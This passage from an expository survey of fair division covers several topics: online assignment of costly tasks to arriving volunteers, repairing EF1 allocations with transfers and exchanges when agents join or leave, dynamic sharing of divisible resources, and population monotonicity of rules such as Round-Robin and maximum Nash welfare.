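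Suppose $r$ volunteers remain, including the one who has just arrived. The rule ensures that the number of remaining tasks each type finds costly is at most $2r$ times that type's share. It gives the new volunteer $3/(2r)$ of the remaining tasks that she finds costly, rounded up, so she never does more than three times her share. For example, if 30 volunteers remain and she finds 60 of the remaining tasks costly, she does three of them, while an equal split would give her two.

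Having each volunteer take one and a half times an equal split builds up a reserve against bad luck. Suppose 75 of 100 volunteers have arrived. Of the tasks that every volunteer finds costly, an equal pace would leave a quarter, but this rule leaves about an eighth. A future type may care about an unlucky selection of tasks, of which more than an eighth remain, but the rule can tolerate up to half of that type's original allowance.

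To choose the tasks without a lottery, the algorithm computes a danger score. For each type and each later stage, it takes every set of costly tasks that would break the limit if they all survived, and adds up bounds on the probability that random choices would leave each set intact. If the score is below 1, no type is currently over its limit. At the start, each type contributes less than $1/n$, so the total is below 1 if there are at most $n$ types. A random choice of tasks doesn't raise the score on average, so at least one choice keeps it below 1.

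The factor can't fall below 2 in general. Suppose 30 volunteers face 60 tasks in six groups of ten. One type of volunteer finds every task burdensome and has a share of 2. For each choice of three groups, another type finds only those 30 tasks burdensome and has a share of 1, which makes 21 types in all. If a volunteer who finds everything burdensome arrives first, she can do at most three tasks without reaching twice her share, so she leaves at least three groups untouched. The other 29 volunteers may all find exactly those three groups burdensome. They have to divide those 30 tasks among themselves, so at least one of them does two or more, which is at least twice her share.

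A similar example with four groups and seven types shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3/2. With two types, every volunteer can stay within her exact share. Li and colleagues leave open at what point exact shares stop being possible, and whether the safe-residual method can give a constant factor for general additive costs.

### Tossing coins for two volunteers

Lotteries achieve a constant factor without a list of types, as long as the adversary fixes all costs in advance. Li, Wang and Wu measure this factor by taking the worst-off volunteer's factor in each outcome, or 1 if everyone is within her share, and averaging it over the draws. For two volunteers with binary costs, the best possible average is 5/4, compared with 2 for deterministic rules.

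To see why it can't be lower, suppose volunteer 1 finds a very large number of tasks costly and volunteer 2 finds only two of them costly, chosen at random. If volunteer 1 does a fraction $x/2$ of the tasks, her factor is $x$. Both of volunteer 2's costly tasks remain with probability about $(1-x/2)^2$, and her factor is then 2. The average of the larger factor, with a minimum of 1, is

$$\begin{cases}1+(1-x/2)^2 & \text{if } x\le 1,\\[2pt] x+(2-x)(1-x/2)^2 & \text{if } 1\le x\le 2.\end{cases}$$

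As $x$ increases, the first expression falls and the second rises, so the best choice is $x=1$, which gives an average of $1+1/4$, compared with 1.36 at $x=0.8$ and about 1.33 at $x=1.2$. By Yao's principle, every lottery does no better than $1+1/4$ on some fixed pair.

A simple lottery achieves 5/4 for all binary costs. Volunteer 1 does every task that is free for her and a random half of her costly ones, rounded up, which keeps her within her share. Volunteer 2 does the rest. Let her share be $\mu$. She finds at most $2\mu$ tasks costly, so the tasks that both volunteers find costly form at most $\mu$ pairs, with perhaps one task left over. She exceeds her share by at most the number of pairs in which she gets both tasks. This happens to each pair with probability at most 1/4, so on average she exceeds her share by at most $\mu/4$.

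### Why the switching point is random

In large groups, the best average factor for binary costs rises to 3/2. The lower limit comes from Li, Wang and Wu's example for goods, adapted to $2n$ tasks. The first half of the volunteers find every task costly, and the rest find only $n$ hidden tasks costly. If an early volunteer does three tasks, her factor is 3/2. Otherwise, nearly half the time, the early volunteers do fewer than half of the hidden tasks, so some later volunteer has to do two hidden tasks, which is twice her share.

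To approach 3/2, the organiser can use two sizes of assignment. A small one gives a volunteer at most her share of costly tasks, and a large one up to one and a half times that share. Small assignments leave more work for later volunteers, so Li, Wang and Wu call them aggressive.

Suppose the first $h$ volunteers mind all the tasks, while later volunteers mind only $n$ hidden tasks and each have a share of 1. The result depends on which assignments the organiser has used before the later volunteers arrive.

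- After only small assignments, the $h$ volunteers have done about $h$ hidden tasks on average. Up to half the time they have done fewer, and someone later may have to do two. The worst factor is then 1 or 2 with roughly equal probability, or 3/2 on average.
- After many large assignments, the volunteers have almost certainly done enough hidden tasks, and the worst factor is 3/2.
- Just after the first large assignment, one volunteer may already have a factor of 3/2, but the few extra tasks don't make up for bad luck. The worst factor is then 3/2 or 2, and the average can approach 7/4.

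If the organiser always switched after the same number of volunteers, the adversary could reveal the hidden tasks just afterwards. The algorithm therefore draws the number of small rounds at random from 1 to about $n^{2/5}$ before anyone arrives. Each large round adds at least a third of a hidden task on average, while random variation is about the square root of the number of rounds, so the dangerous period after the switch lasts about $n^{1/5}$ rounds. The chance that the adversary reveals the tasks during this period is of order $n^{-1/5}$. Once at most $n$ tasks are costly to every volunteer so far, the algorithm spreads the remaining work evenly.

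This method matters mainly because it shows that 3/2 is the right limit. With the constants in the proof, there must be more than 400 million volunteers before its guarantee is better than that of a simpler rule. The simpler rule uses large assignments from the start and keeps the average below 1.755 for every group size.

### Guarantees that almost always hold

The simpler rule also keeps everyone within twice her share, except with probability at most $e^{-n/48}$. This bound is about 12% for 100 volunteers and 0.003% for 500. No comparable guarantee is possible for goods, because the limit that Chawla and colleagues proved rules out achieving a constant fraction of the maximin share with probability approaching 1.

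No lottery can guarantee a factor smaller than 2 here. Suppose the first volunteer finds all $2n$ tasks costly and the others mind only $n$ of them, chosen at random. If she does four tasks, she has twice her share. If she does three or fewer, then in a large group there is at least about a one-in-eight chance that she does none of the tasks the others mind. That leaves $n$ costly tasks for $n-1$ volunteers, so at least one of them must do twice their share or more.

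For general additive costs, Li, Wang and Wu also achieve a factor approaching 2, both on average and with probability at least $1-1/n$. Before anyone arrives, the organiser sets the fraction of the remaining tasks that each volunteer will take. Pairwise rounding, which Li, Wang and Wu also use for goods, then turns these fractions into whole tasks. In nearly every outcome, the cost of a volunteer's fractional tasks is little more than her share. Rounding adds less than the cost of one task, and each task costs her at most her share.

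Equal fractions would give everyone at most one share on average, but luck matters more when few volunteers remain. The schedule therefore gives early volunteers slightly more and leaves less for the last ones. The organiser doesn't have to compute anyone's maximin share.

The best possible average factors lie in these ranges:

| Volunteers | Binary costs | Additive costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
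| 3 | 1.296 to 1.298 | 1.296 to 1.889 |
| 4 | 1.316 to 1.672 | 1.316 to 2.213 |
| Very many | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |

For additive costs, a different schedule keeps the average below 2.594 for every group size.

These lotteries don't protect against an adaptive adversary. If volunteers can see which tasks remain and this affects their costs, each may find exactly those tasks costly, whatever the earlier draws were. With enough tasks, the worst factor is then close to $n$ in every outcome.

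## Repairing an allocation after someone joins or leaves

The rules described so far for indivisible goods and tasks rarely move an item after allocating it. That suits a relief depot, because families take their tents home. But an organisation that shares equipment among its own teams can reallocate it when a team joins or leaves. Moving equipment disrupts the teams using it, so the organisation wants to restore fairness with few changes.

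Suppose three research teams share 12 identical laptops, four each, and a fourth team arrives with none. EF1 fails because the new team would envy a team with four laptops even if one of those laptops were removed. If each of the old teams gives up one laptop, all four teams have three and EF1 holds again. Two transfers would not be enough, because the new team would have two laptops while at least one other team still had four.

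A larger group doesn't need more transfers. If 100 teams have four laptops each, three transfers are still enough, because the other 97 teams can keep their fourth laptop under EF1.

Now suppose four teams have three laptops each and one team leaves. The other three still have equal bundles, and the manager can give each of them one of the three laptops left behind without taking any laptops away from them.

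When an agent leaves, the remaining bundles don't change, so an allocation that was EF1 is still EF1 for the agents who stay, even when goods and valuations differ. The manager can then hand out the goods left behind by envy-cycle elimination, which never makes anyone worse off. The difficult repairs are therefore the ones that follow an arrival.

### Limiting disruptions when the resource is divisible

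*Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (Vardi, Psomas and Friedman, 2022) studies a single uniform resource, such as the memory of a cloud computing platform. Keeping all shares equal would mean taking a little from every user whenever a new one arrives. The model instead limits how many users may lose anything at each arrival, and nobody may lose anything when a user leaves. It doesn't limit how many users gain, because a user can ignore extra memory.

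The fairness ratio measures the resulting unfairness. When $t$ users are present, it is the smallest share divided by the equal share, $1/t$. A rule's guarantee is the lowest ratio the rule can produce.

Suppose the platform has room for three users and may disrupt one of them at each arrival. The best rule gives the first two users 4/7 and 3/7, then halves the larger share when the third arrives, which leaves 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The fairness ratio is 6/7 with two users and with three. The obvious rule, halving the largest share at every arrival, gives two users 1/2 each but three users 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the fairness ratio falls to 3/4.

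For larger groups, the optimal algorithm fixes a target ratio $\sigma$. When user $t$ arrives, it gives her $\sigma/t$ and cuts the $d$ largest existing shares to the same size, where $d$ is the number of disruptions allowed. Each arrival therefore produces $d+1$ equal shares. When $n$ users are present, the largest remaining shares date from the time when there were about $nd/(d+1)$ users. Adding up all the shares gives roughly

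$$(d+1)\,\sigma\,\ln\frac{d+1}{d},$$

which can't exceed 1. The best ratio for an unlimited number of users is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(d+1)\ln\frac{d+1}{d}}.$$

| Disruptions allowed | Smallest share, as a fraction of an equal share |
|---|---|
| One every 20,000 arrivals | About 10% |
| One every three arrivals | 54% |
| One every two arrivals | 61% |
| One per arrival | 72% |
| Two per arrival | 82% |
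| Five per arrival | 91% |
| Ten per arrival | 95% |

With one disruption per arrival, the size of the group hardly affects the ratio, which is 0.727 for 100 users and 0.721 for a billion. The first three rows build on *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (Friedman, Psomas and Vardi, 2017), which showed that fairness falls only logarithmically as disruptions become rarer. Even a platform that never disrupts anyone can guarantee 19% of an equal share if it has room for at most 100 users.

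If the platform may disrupt users only rarely, it must keep some memory idle. Otherwise, when all the memory is in use and the next arrival may not disrupt anyone, the new user gets nothing. If at least one disruption is allowed per arrival, the platform can always use all its memory without lowering the ratio.

After a departure, the platform can restore the optimal shares by raising the shares of the remaining users, because the optimal shares depend only on how many users are present. In the three-user example, if the user with 3/7 leaves, the platform raises the other two shares from 2/7 each to 4/7 and 3/7. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of arrivals and departures, including when users return. Kash and colleagues found returning users very difficult to handle in clusters that cannot take resources back.

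The same 2017 paper shows that the general problem is NP-hard when users need several resources in fixed proportions. A fast algorithm for every case would therefore also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

### Divisible resources and different tastes

All units of memory are alike, so half of one user's share is as useful to a newcomer as half of another's. *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (Li, Li and Li, 2018) considers a resource that varies from part to part, like Walsh's cake, and players who value the parts differently. When a player arrives, the algorithm may take some of the resource from one earlier player. If it could take nothing back, it could not guarantee any positive fraction.

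When player $i$ arrives, their first algorithm cuts each earlier player's holding into about $2i(3+\ln i)$ pieces that its holder values equally. It works out how many pieces each holder must keep to stay above the new guarantee. The newcomer then takes her favourite set of spare pieces from one of them. After $i$ arrivals, every player has at least a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2(3+\ln i)}$$

of her proportional share. This is about 1/15 for 100 players, far below the 72% that is possible when the resource is uniform. It is unclear how much of this loss is necessary, because the only upper limit that Li, Li and Li give for proportionality is the same 72%.

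Limiting envy is harder. A second algorithm cuts each existing player's share into $i$ pieces that the player values equally and gives the newcomer her favourite piece. No player then values another's share at more than $i$ times her own.

Li, Li and Li show that no algorithm can do much better. In their example, the first player values the whole resource evenly, and each newcomer wants only what the first player still holds. To limit a newcomer's envy, the algorithm has to give her some of it. The first player loses part of her share at every arrival, until she envies the second player, who has lost nothing. For 100 players, their argument shows that someone must value another player's share at about 17 times her own. For $n$ players, this factor is at least of order $n/\log n$.

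Li, Li and Li add that the same bounds hold with departures if the algorithm leaves a departing player's share unallocated. This guarantee is weak after many departures because it depends on the total number of players who have arrived. If 99 of 100 players leave, the remaining player may have only a small part of the resource while the rest sits unused. They left indivisible goods for future work.

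### Restoring EF1 one transfer at a time

In *Fair Division in a Variable Setting* (2024, revised 2026), Chandramouleeswaran, Nimbhorkar and Rathi studied how to repair any allocation of indivisible goods that is not EF1, such as one where a newcomer has just arrived with an empty bundle. The allocator moves one good at a time from one agent to another until EF1 holds.

Each move has to be a valid transfer, which creates no new violation of EF1 and makes no existing one worse. The violation that agent $i$ feels towards agent $j$ is

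$$\varepsilon_{i\to j}=\min_{g\in A_j} v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\})-v_i(A_i),$$

the envy that remains after the most helpful removal. EF1 holds if this number is zero or negative for every pair. A transfer is valid if afterwards every $\varepsilon_{i\to j}$ is either zero or negative, or no larger than before.

The condition protects people during the repair. Without it, an allocator could take a team's best equipment today and promise to compensate the team next month.

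If all agents have the same valuation, a greedy algorithm always succeeds. In the following example, three teams share six pieces of equipment, and a fourth team has just arrived.

| Team | Values of its goods | Total | Total without its best good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 0 |

Taking the best good from the richest team would not be a valid transfer. It would leave team 1 with a total of 2, and team 1 would then envy teams 2 and 3 even after their best goods were removed.

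The greedy algorithm instead takes a good from the team whose bundle is worth the most without its best good, team 2, and gives it to the poorest team, team 4. Team 2's bundle is now worth 4 and team 4's is worth 5. No team's bundle is worth more than 3 without its best good, so this one transfer has restored EF1.

The same choice always gives a valid transfer.

- Nobody develops EF1-envy towards the recipient. She was the poorest agent, and removing the good she has just received leaves her with what she had before.
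- The donor doesn't develop EF1-envy towards anyone. What she has left is worth at least as much as any other agent's bundle without its best good.
- If the poorest agent has no EF1-envy towards the chosen donor, then nobody has EF1-envy towards anyone, and the algorithm can stop.

No agent both gives up and receives goods during the algorithm, so each good moves at most once and $m$ goods need at most $m$ transfers. The result does not require additive valuations, as long as extra goods never make a bundle worse. A similar algorithm works for tasks if all agents have the same costs. With a mixture of goods and tasks, an allocation can get stuck even when all agents have the same additive valuation.

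### The fewest transfers

The greedy algorithm may make more transfers than necessary. Suppose one team holds two machines worth 30 each, three worth 20 each, and 60 small items worth 1 each. Two new teams arrive with nothing.

The greedy algorithm gives each new team a machine worth 30 and another worth 20, then gives the last machine to one of them. The new teams have 70 and 50, and the old team has 60. This allocation still isn't EF1, because the team with 50 would envy the old team even if one small item were removed. The algorithm also has to move five small items, for a total of ten transfers.

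Five transfers are enough. The manager can give both machines worth 30 to one new team and all three worth 20 to the other, so that every team has 60. These transfers are all valid if each machine goes to whichever new team's machines are worth less in total at that point.

To find this solution, the manager must notice that the machines can be split into two groups with equal totals. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues use a version with many newcomers to prove that finding the smallest number of valid transfers is NP-hard, even when everyone has the same additive valuation. An organisation with a few dozen goods can often find the best repair by computer. With larger stocks, it can use the greedy algorithm and accept some unnecessary moves.

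### Agents who disagree about what is useful

When valuations differ, valid transfers sometimes cannot restore EF1. Deciding whether they can is NP-hard even if every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, values are additive, and only one agent has EF1-envy.

The proof uses bystanders who hold nothing they value. One agent needs $k$ more goods to stop her EF1-envy. For certain pairs of goods, a bystander values exactly those two and develops EF1-envy only if both end up in the same bundle. The agent therefore has to collect $k$ goods that include none of these pairs. Finding such a collection is the independent set problem, an NP-hard problem about networks.

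Valid transfers can always restore EF1 when values are binary and each good is valuable to at most two agents and always stays with one of them. But a single newcomer may set off a long chain of transfers. Suppose agent 2 has two goods, agent 3 has three and agent 4 has four. Agents 2 and 3 each value their own goods and those of the next agent, and agent 4 values only her own. Agent 1 arrives with nothing and values only agent 2's goods.

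Agent 1 needs one of those goods. If agent 2 gave one up immediately, she would develop EF1-envy towards agent 3. Agent 3 could not give agent 2 a good without developing EF1-envy towards agent 4. So agent 4 first gives a good to agent 3, agent 3 gives one to agent 2, and only then can agent 2 give one to agent 1. In a group of $n$ agents, getting one good to an unhappy agent may take as many as $n-1$ transfers.

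The problem becomes harder still with binary valuations that aren't additive, where each extra good adds either 0 or 1 to a bundle's value depending on what else is in it. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues prove that deciding whether a repair exists for these valuations is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They state this result both for valid transfers alone and for transfers combined with exchanges of one good for another. But in the cases their proof constructs, no single transfer is valid and every step is an exchange, so the proof covers only the version with exchanges.

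PSPACE-completeness also suggests that some repairs need an extremely long sequence of steps. If every possible repair had a reasonably short sequence, a computer could check a proposed sequence quickly, and the problem would be in NP. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are outside NP.

### Counting only the goods that change owner

Some organisations can make all the changes overnight, so the allocation doesn't have to be fair halfway through. In *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods*, Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026) therefore place no conditions on the intermediate steps and count the goods whose owner differs between the first and last allocations.

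They show the difference with three agents and five goods. The goods can be two tents, two stoves and a lamp, each worth 0 or 1 to each agent.

| Agent | Holds | Values at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two tents | Stoves and lamp |
| 2 | Two stoves | Tents and lamp |
| 3 | Lamp | Everything |

Agents 1 and 2 each value their own bundle at 0 and the other's at 2, so both have EF1-envy. Agent 3 values its own bundle at 1 and each of the other bundles at 2, which EF1 allows.

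If agents 1 and 2 trade a tent for a stove, each has one good she values. Each also values the other's bundle at 1, and agent 3's position hasn't changed. The allocation is now EF1, and only two goods have changed owner. Moving one good would not have been enough, because at least one of the first two agents would still have had nothing she values while another agent had at least two goods she values.

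Yet no first transfer is valid.

- If agent 1 gives a tent to agent 2, or agent 2 gives a stove to agent 1, the recipient has three goods. Agent 3 values that bundle at 2 even without one good, which is more than her lamp is worth to her.
- If agent 1 gives a tent to agent 3, then agent 3 has a tent and the lamp. Agent 2 values both and holds only stoves, so she develops EF1-envy towards agent 3.
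- If agent 2 gives a stove to agent 3, agent 1 develops EF1-envy towards agent 3 for the same reason.
- If agent 3 gives away the lamp, she has nothing and the recipient has three goods.

The new envy would last only until the second half of the trade. Requiring every transfer to be valid is sensible if the moves are months apart or if someone might stop the process halfway, but it is too strict for two people who can swap a tent and a stove on the spot.

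Repairs can get stuck in the same way when a newcomer joins an EF1 allocation. Suppose agent 1 holds two tents and agent 2 holds two stoves. Agent 1 values each tent at 1 and each stove at 2, while agent 2 values each tent at 2 and each stove at 1. Each agent values their own bundle at 2 and the other's at 4. Removing one good from the other's bundle lowers its value to 2, so the allocation barely satisfies EF1.

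Now agent 3 arrives and values every good at 1. No valid transfer exists, because if agent 1 or 2 gave up a good, she would have only one left and would develop EF1-envy towards the other. But if agents 1 and 2 had exchanged bundles before agent 3 arrived, each would have had a bundle worth 4, and either could have given agent 3 a good without developing EF1-envy. That one transfer would have restored EF1. So one EF1 allocation can be much easier to repair than another.

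Bredereck and colleagues show that, even if the intermediate steps are ignored, it is NP-hard to find an EF1 allocation that changes the owners of as few goods as possible. This holds even for two agents with additive valuations. Round-Robin easily finds an EF1 allocation from scratch, but the result may be very different from the current allocation.

| Additive valuations | Two agents | Fixed number of agents, three or more | Any number of agents |
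|---|---|---|---|
| General | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Identical | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Binary | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Identical and binary | Fast | Fast | Fast |

Very small repairs are still practical, because a computer can try them all. With ten agents and 100 goods, there are about 400,000 ways to move exactly two goods. That number grows very quickly with the number of moves, and Bredereck and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

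### Exchanging goods between agents

Each agent may have a fixed number of places for goods, as museum branches do for exhibits. *Reforming an Unfair Allocation by Exchanging Goods* (Yuen, Igarashi and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows only exchanges, in which two agents trade one good each. Exchanges can't help a newcomer who has nothing to trade. They become useful once transfers have given her enough goods but not necessarily the right ones.

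If each of $n$ agents holds $s$ goods, exchanges can always reach an EF1 allocation, because Round-Robin produces one with the same bundle sizes. Yuen and colleagues show that about $s(n-1)/2$ exchanges are always enough and that some cases need nearly that many. In the worst case, a repair for ten agents with ten goods each could therefore take about 45 exchanges and move 90 of the 100 goods.

The manager may also want to reach a particular new allocation through steps that are all EF1. Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2023) found in *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges* that this can be impossible even with two agents and eight goods, when the first and last allocations are both EF1.

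| | Goods 1 and 2 | Goods 3 to 6 | Goods 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each to agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of each to agent 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Holder at the start | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |

Each agent prefers the other's bundle, and the manager would like them to swap. But if agent 1 trades good 1 for good 3, her bundle is worth 5 to her, and she values the other bundle at 6 even without its best good. If agent 1 trades good 7 for good 3 instead, agent 2's bundle is worth 3 to him, and he values the other bundle at 4 even without its best good. Every other first exchange is equivalent to one of these, so the agents can't begin a swap that would make both better off.

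Igarashi and colleagues show that a path always exists for two agents with identical or binary additive valuations. For general additive valuations and any number of agents, deciding whether a path exists is PSPACE-complete.

Allowing slightly more envy at the intermediate steps doesn't solve the problem. Frank and Suksompong (2026) prove in *Reconfiguration in Fair Division Revisited* that for any fixed $k$, there are EF1 allocations with the same bundle sizes that exchanges can't connect, even if the intermediate allocations only have to be envy-free up to $k$ goods.

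They found a more useful result for allocations in which agents took turns picking, as in Round-Robin, each picking once per round except perhaps in the last. If two such allocations have the same bundle sizes, a sequence of exchanges can always turn one into the other so that, at every step, removing two goods is enough to eliminate any envy. An organisation that expects to rearrange its goods later therefore has a reason to let agents take turns at the start. Allowing transfers as well as exchanges also helps. Frank and Suksompong show that, if all agents have the same additive valuation, the allocator can then move between any two EF1 allocations and keep EF1 at every step.

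### Long sequences of arrivals and departures

These results for indivisible goods concern one repair or one planned rearrangement. An organisation whose teams come and go for years also needs to know how many goods it will have to move in total.

When goods are identical and a newcomer brings the number of agents to $t$, she needs $m/t$ goods, rounded down. That many transfers are enough if the other agents had almost equal bundles. For example, if a manager starts with one team and 60 laptops, and nine more teams arrive one after another, the manager moves 30 laptops for the second team, 20 for the third, 15 for the fourth, and so on, down to six for the tenth. That makes 114 moves in total, fewer than two per laptop. The general bound of $m$ transfers per repair would allow 540.

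Repeated departures can make the total number of transfers grow without limit. Suppose the fourth team in the first example leaves every summer and returns every autumn. If the other teams take over its three laptops each time, the manager has to make three transfers every autumn. Locking the laptops away each summer would avoid these transfers but leave a quarter of the stock idle.

None of these papers gives an equivalent of the table for divisible resources that covers different goods and valuations. Such a table would show how much fairness an allocator can maintain indefinitely with a given number of transfers per arrival. Past arrivals and departures have no lasting effect in the divisible model, but with indivisible goods, past repairs determine who holds what. Some EF1 allocations have no valid first transfer when the next agent arrives. There is no known general rule for choosing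 the repair that will make later arrivals easiest to handle.

Newcomers also bring nothing to compensate the agents who must give something up. An allocator has more options when the group is fixed and new goods arrive. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (Huang and Teh, 2026) studies reassignments in that model that leave every agent at least as well off as before.

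## How a change in the number of agents should affect the others

A repair can restore EF1 after an arrival while leaving an existing agent better off. In the earlier example with two tents and two stoves, agent 1 held the tents, agent 2 held the stoves, and each preferred the other's bundle. When agent 3 arrives, one EF1 allocation gives agent 1 both stoves and each of the others a tent. Agent 1's bundle is now worth 4 to her instead of 2, even though the same four goods are split among more agents.

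Population monotonicity forbids this if the same rule produced both allocations. Let $A_i(N)$ be the bundle that a rule gives agent $i$ when the agents in $N$ share a fixed stock. The rule is population monotone if, for every agent $i$ in $N$ and every newcomer $j$,

$$v_i\big(A_i(N\cup\{j\})\big)\le v_i\big(A_i(N)\big).$$

A monotone rule makes nobody already present better off when an agent joins, and nobody who stays worse off when one leaves. For example, if the rule gives agent 1 both stoves when three agents share the goods, it must leave her at least as well off when one of the others leaves.

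Population monotonicity compares the allocations a rule chooses before and after the number of agents changes. It doesn't limit how many goods change hands, so a monotone rule may redistribute all the goods whenever someone arrives.

The main argument for the condition is solidarity. The economist William Thomson proposed that when circumstances change through no fault of the remaining agents, they should all gain or all lose. If another claimant arrives and the goods stay the same, someone has to give something up, and it would be odd if one agent gained while the others lost. An agent who gains from extra claimants also has a reason to invite them.

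Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, recall a famous violation of monotonicity in American politics. Under an old method of allocating seats in Congress, the admission of Oklahoma would have given Maine more seats. Such paradoxes pushed legislators towards the present method, which avoids them but can give a state fewer seats than its proportional number rounded down, or more than that number rounded up. This suggests that people care about monotonicity, though the evidence comes from one institution.

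Monotonicity alone doesn't make a rule fair. Under serial dictatorship, the first agent takes everything she values, the second takes everything she values from the rest, and so on. A newcomer at the end of the line doesn't change what the others receive, so the rule is monotone, but the first agent may take all the goods.

### Taking turns

Round-Robin is monotone and EF1 for additive valuations if the agents keep a fixed order. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, prove a more general result about picking sequences, which are lists of the order in which agents pick. A family of sequences is monotone if adding an agent only inserts that agent's turns into the old list and removes the same number of old turns from the end.

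The proof compares the old agents' turns with and without the newcomer. At each turn, the goods available with the newcomer present are a subset of those available without her. If an old agent's original choice is still available, she takes it again. Otherwise, she takes a good she values no more than her original choice. An old agent may also lose a turn at the end.

Suppose three research teams share six pieces of equipment, and then a fourth team joins.

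| | Camera | Printer | Drone | Laptop | Scanner | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Team 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Team 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Team 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

With three teams, the picking order is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Team 1 gets the camera and laptop, team 2 the printer and scanner, and team 3 the drone and projector. With four teams, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2. The first three picks stay the same, but team 4 takes the laptop, so team 1 takes the scanner and team 2 the projector.

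| | Value with three teams | Value with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Team 2 | 15 | 14 |
| Team 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Team 4 | – | 9 |

None of the existing teams gains, as the theorem guarantees, but three goods change owners even though the newcomer receives only one. Moving only the laptop from team 1 to team 4 would also have restored EF1. In the same pattern with 100 teams and 200 goods, one arrival can change the owner of 100 goods.

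The fixed order matters because if the manager draws a new order whenever a team joins, a team that used to pick last may pick first and gain.

Picking sequences also work for agents with different entitlements, such as coalition parties dividing up ministries. Divisor methods give each turn to the party that has had the fewest turns relative to its size, and they differ in how they count the turns. Chakraborty and colleagues show that every divisor method is monotone.

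The quota method, which also caps each party's turns at its proportional share so far, rounded up, isn't monotone. In one example, party 1 has weight 3 and parties 2, 3 and 4 have weight 1 each. Party 1 values the three ministries, Finance, Health and Culture, at 2, 1 and 0, and the other parties want only Health. Party 1 picks Finance, party 2 picks Health, and party 1 is left with Culture, for a total value of 2.

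Now party 5 joins with weight 2 and wants only Culture. The quota method gives it the second turn in place of party 2, and party 1 keeps the first and third. Party 5 takes Culture, so party 1 gets Health as well as Finance, for a total of 3. A divisor method would keep party 2 ahead of party 1's second turn.

Turn-taking loses efficiency because it takes into account which good an agent likes best at each turn, but not by how much. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with two agents who rank six goods in the same order. Agent 1 values them at 100, 99, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 at 100, 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95. Round-Robin gives agent 1 a bundle worth 104 and agent 2 one worth 291. Both agents would do better if agent 1 took the first two goods, worth 199, and agent 2 took the other four, worth 386. No rule that uses only rankings can always be both EF1 and Pareto optimal.

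### Why maximum Nash welfare fails

Maximum Nash welfare uses the agents' values themselves and chooses the allocation with the largest product of those values. If every allocation leaves some agent with zero value, the rule first maximizes the number of agents with positive value and then the product of their values. For a given total, the product is larger when the values are more equal, as 5 × 5 is more than 8 × 2. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for additive valuations, the resulting allocation is always EF1 and Pareto optimal.

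Chakraborty and colleagues show with four goods that this rule isn't population monotone.

| | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Value to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Good 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Good 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Good 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Before agent 3 arrives, agent 1 gets goods 1 and 3, and agent 2 gets goods 2 and 4. Each agent's goods are worth 5 to them, so the product of the values is 25. After agent 3 arrives, the allocation with the largest product gives goods 2 and 3 to agent 1, good 4 to agent 2, and good 1 to agent 3. The product is $6\times3\times2=36$. The arrival raises agent 1's value from 5 to 6 and lowers agent 2's from 5 to 3.

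Agent 3 takes good 1 from agent 1, whose remaining goods are worth 3 to her. Moving good 2 from agent 2 to agent 1 then doubles agent 1's value and reduces agent 2's by 40%, so the product of the agents' values rises from 30 to 36. But agent 1 lost a good worth 2 and received one worth 3, so she is better off than before agent 3 arrived. The rule can't compensate her by a smaller amount, because good 2 is indivisible.

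If the goods were divisible, the same rule would split good 2 in both cases. Agent 1 would get 5/12 of it before the arrival and half afterwards, but other changes would leave her worse off overall.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole goods, two agents | 5 | 5 | – |
| Whole goods, three agents | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Divisible goods, two agents | 6.25 | 4.17 | – |
| Divisible goods, three agents | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

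A small change in the ideal split of good 2 thus becomes a complete change of owner when the good is whole.

### Cake cutting

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, prove that maximum Nash welfare is monotone for a divisible cake with additive values. It is also envy-free and Pareto optimal. Even in this setting, cut-and-choose and the other classic procedures they checked all violate monotonicity.

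Their proof considers the case where an agent leaves. Suppose one remaining agent loses, another gains, and the second now holds a slice that used to belong to the first. We can return part of that slice, stopping as soon as either agent is back to her old value. The old division was optimal when the first agent had more and the second had less than they do now. The slice is therefore at least as useful to the first agent now, and returning part of it can't lower the product. Repeating this step leaves nobody worse off than before the departure.

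The four-good example shows where the argument fails for whole goods. When agent 3 leaves, agent 1's value falls from 6 to 5, and agent 2 now holds good 2, which agent 1 used to have. Returning a third of good 2 would bring agent 1 back to 6 and raise the product from 25 to 26, but the good can't be split, and returning all of it would lower the product to 24. The rule therefore leaves it with agent 2.

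The same proof works for any rule that maximizes the sum of a concave function of the agents' values, where each extra unit of value counts no more than the one before. Maximum Nash welfare uses the logarithm as this function. Maximizing total value also fits this form, so it is monotone too, but it can leave an agent with nothing.

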